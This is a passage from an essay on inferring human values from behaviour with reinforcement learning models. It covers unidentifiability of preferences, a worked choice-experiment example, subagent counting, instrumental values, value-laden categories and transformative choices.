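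Critics reply that the same argument would apply to physics. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet few people doubt that simplicity helps physicists find the real laws. They add that a believable account of a person can be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce that person's behaviour, since the behaviour comes from a complicated brain. This is a good reply to the claim that believable pairs are longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture, but a weaker one to the reversed pair. Simplicity might favour the original pair by the length of two minus signs, but that is weak grounds for concluding that someone likes running.

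Psychologists have more evidence than is assumed in the argument, because they can study the brain and body and ask people what they want. They still need assumptions to interpret that evidence. For example, they might assume that food is rewarding to a hungry person, which rules out a planner that always picks the worst option. An assumption that separates preferences from biases is harder to find. A brain scan will not show that paying more for better chocolate is a preference while paying more because of a social security number is a bias.

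### One choice record with three explanations

Less extreme versions of the problem affect ordinary experiments. Suppose a volunteer plays many short games, each with two new buttons. In each game she presses one button, wins a point and chooses again. She chooses the same button again in 60 per cent of games in January and 69 per cent in March.

A simple model can explain the January figure with a learning rate of 0.2 and a reward of 1. One win raises the button's value from 0 to 0.2, and in the model a difference of 0.2 gives a 60 per cent chance of pressing it again. The March figure requires a difference of 0.4, which could arise in at least three ways.

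| What changed by March | Learning rate | Reward for a win | Value after 1 win | Value after 20 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She learns faster | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| She has a new goal, to beat a friend's score, so each point matters twice as much | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.98 |
| She has an extra module, rewarded by the experimenter's smile after each win | 0.2 in each module | 1 in each module | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.99 + 0.99 = 1.98 |

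The short games cannot distinguish between these explanations or rule out that her choices have become less random. Longer games would help, because after 20 wins on one button the fast learner would press it again about 88 per cent of the time, and the other two about 98 per cent of the time.

The researcher could not tell the new goal from the extra module as long as every win came with a smile. She could ask the player beforehand what he or she was trying to do, and let the player play alone for part of the session. If the effect disappeared when the experimenter left the room, the smile must have mattered. But this would not show that smiles have their own learner, because two learners with the same learning rate behave exactly like a single learner whose reward is the sum of points and smiles. To find separate learners, the researcher would have to make one reward suddenly worthless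 or important, as in the experiment with salt-deprived rats, and see whether the player's choices changed before any new experience.

### Counting the learners

Even a result like that would not by itself show how many learners there are because, as Gershman acknowledges, one can rewrite any two-level agent as a single learner with a larger set of states. If there are 100 situations and 3 possible goals, the rewritten agent has 300 states, each a situation paired with a goal. Changing goals becomes an action that moves the agent from, say, "at the junction, training for the marathon" to "at the junction, training for the half marathon". If the choice of goal also depends on the agent's skills or memories, these become part of the state. The rewritten agent makes the same choices as the original.

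Nobody can count a person's subagents from behaviour alone. Researchers have to add assumptions about what a brain can plausibly store and compute, or find evidence from inside it. Brain damage that stopped people revising their goals but left their learning intact would be evidence of two processes. A one-level model could reproduce that pattern afterwards, but would not have predicted it. Sotala's protectors may be a helpful way to describe a man who cannot say no, even if no experiment on his choices could establish whether he has three protectors or one complicated set of habits.

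### Wanting one thing because of another

A researcher who overcame these difficulties would know what a person values, but might not know why. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. A utility function can show that she values being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. Someone who inferred her reward function from her visit to the clinic might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself.

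People often use these connections to work out what others want. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens things that almost everyone values. He proposes that the value of an outcome is its own reward plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose catching flu has a value of −100 for Miriam, and she believes vaccination will cut her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. If the injection has no value of its own, being vaccinated is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If she then learns that she is already immune, vaccination is worth nothing to her because it no longer changes her risk.

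The reasons behind a goal also affect how people revise it. Two women might value a marathon equally, one for her health and the other for the company of her running club. The first has a reason to stop if a doctor advises her against long races, and the second if the club breaks up. A model that stores only the value of the marathon represents both women identically, so it cannot predict which of these events would give each woman a reason to stop.

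De Font-Reaulx himself gives modellers a good answer to this objection. A model-based learner's map of the world contains the reason for each derived value, so the objection applies only to a list of values without the map.

But the map only leads back to outcomes that are rewarding in themselves. De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume on a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no reason for hating pain. A reward function can record that he hates pain, but it cannot show whether he endorses what he finds rewarding. People sometimes do not endorse what they find rewarding. For example, a contented smoker and one who longs to quit may get the same reward from a cigarette.

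A modeller could give the reluctant smoker a second preference, for being a non-smoker, which would explain why she pays for a course to help her quit. This models her conflict well and predicts that the two smokers will behave differently. But both preferences in the model are just numbers that influence what she does. If she says that she really wants to quit and that the craving is something that happens to her, nothing in the model explains why she is right.

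### Values in the way people divide up the world

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that reward is not the only part of a reinforcement learning model that contains a person's values. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy, and she still counts days from sunset. In reinforcement learning terms, her rewards have changed but her states have not. The old states affect what she does, since she might have chosen a different lunch if she had asked herself whether she wanted something spicy.

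Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly values her former way of life. The argument is that how people divide up possibilities carries information about values that their current rewards do not, and that this information has understandable causes, such as upbringing and culture. If so, Aronowitz thinks, the divisions are part of valuing. This also makes a new kind of learning possible. Zaid, who has no interest in birds, spends a lot of time with a brother who loves them and begins to notice what is good or bad for birds when making plans. On this view, he has gained a reason to start caring about them, though not necessarily a decisive one.

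Modellers can reply that a person's states only reflect what that person values or used to value. An agent with limited capacity should use the description of its situation that best balances the quality of its plans against the effort of using that description. A robot that trims the hedges in a garden maze needs to represent their height, but one that only has to find the exit doesn't. An observer could guess each robot's task from its states, but the task came first. On this view, Masha's old categories are left over from old rewards, and she may keep them because replacing them takes effort.

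Aronowitz answers that human categories also have sources other than reward. For example, French speakers watching a film of someone moving tend to mark a new event when the person changes direction, apparently because French tends to use a new verb there. German speakers do not. But nobody would say that French speakers *value* changes of direction, so a category can persist independently of reward without being a value, and Aronowitz needs a way to tell the two apart. One test would be to point out to Masha that she keeps asking about meat and dairy. If she stops without a second thought, the question was only a habit. If she feels uneasy or finds that she would miss asking, Aronowitz's description is more convincing.

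Amir and colleagues give modellers another answer. In their model, a goal shapes an agent's states as well as its rewards. They accept Aronowitz's view that description and valuing are connected, and make it precise. But their model derives an agent's categories from its current goal, so it can explain Masha's case only if her old goal is still partly active.

### Choices that change what a person values

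The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an event such as having a child, which can change what a person finds rewarding, a transformative experience. It is hard to choose one rationally because people cannot fully know beforehand what it will be like or what they will care about afterwards. Suppose a woman without children values her present life at 8 and parenthood at 5, but after having a child would value her old life at 3 and parenthood at 9. Having a child is the wrong choice by her present reward function but the right one by her future reward function, and nothing in either function determines which she should use.

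Modellers can describe the choice with Gershman's two-level design, in which the upper learner can choose between reward functions. Its criterion can stay the same when the lower learner's rewards change. The woman's uncertainty is then a practical problem, which she can reduce by spending time with friends' children or asking parents what surprised them. But the criterion has to be a good one, because expected prediction error, for example, could favour a first dose of heroin, which is likely to feel much better than an inexperienced user expects.

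Shard theorists would instead judge the change by her present values, as they do for heroin. But parenthood, like heroin, may displace many of a person's present concerns, and plenty of people choose it anyway. A modeller can explain the difference by adding that these people already want to become someone who loves a child, and do not want to become someone who needs heroin. This plausibly explains how they decide, but it still judges the choice by the values they had beforehand. Someone who later regrets a choice, or is glad to have been talked into one, may reasonably disagree with those values.
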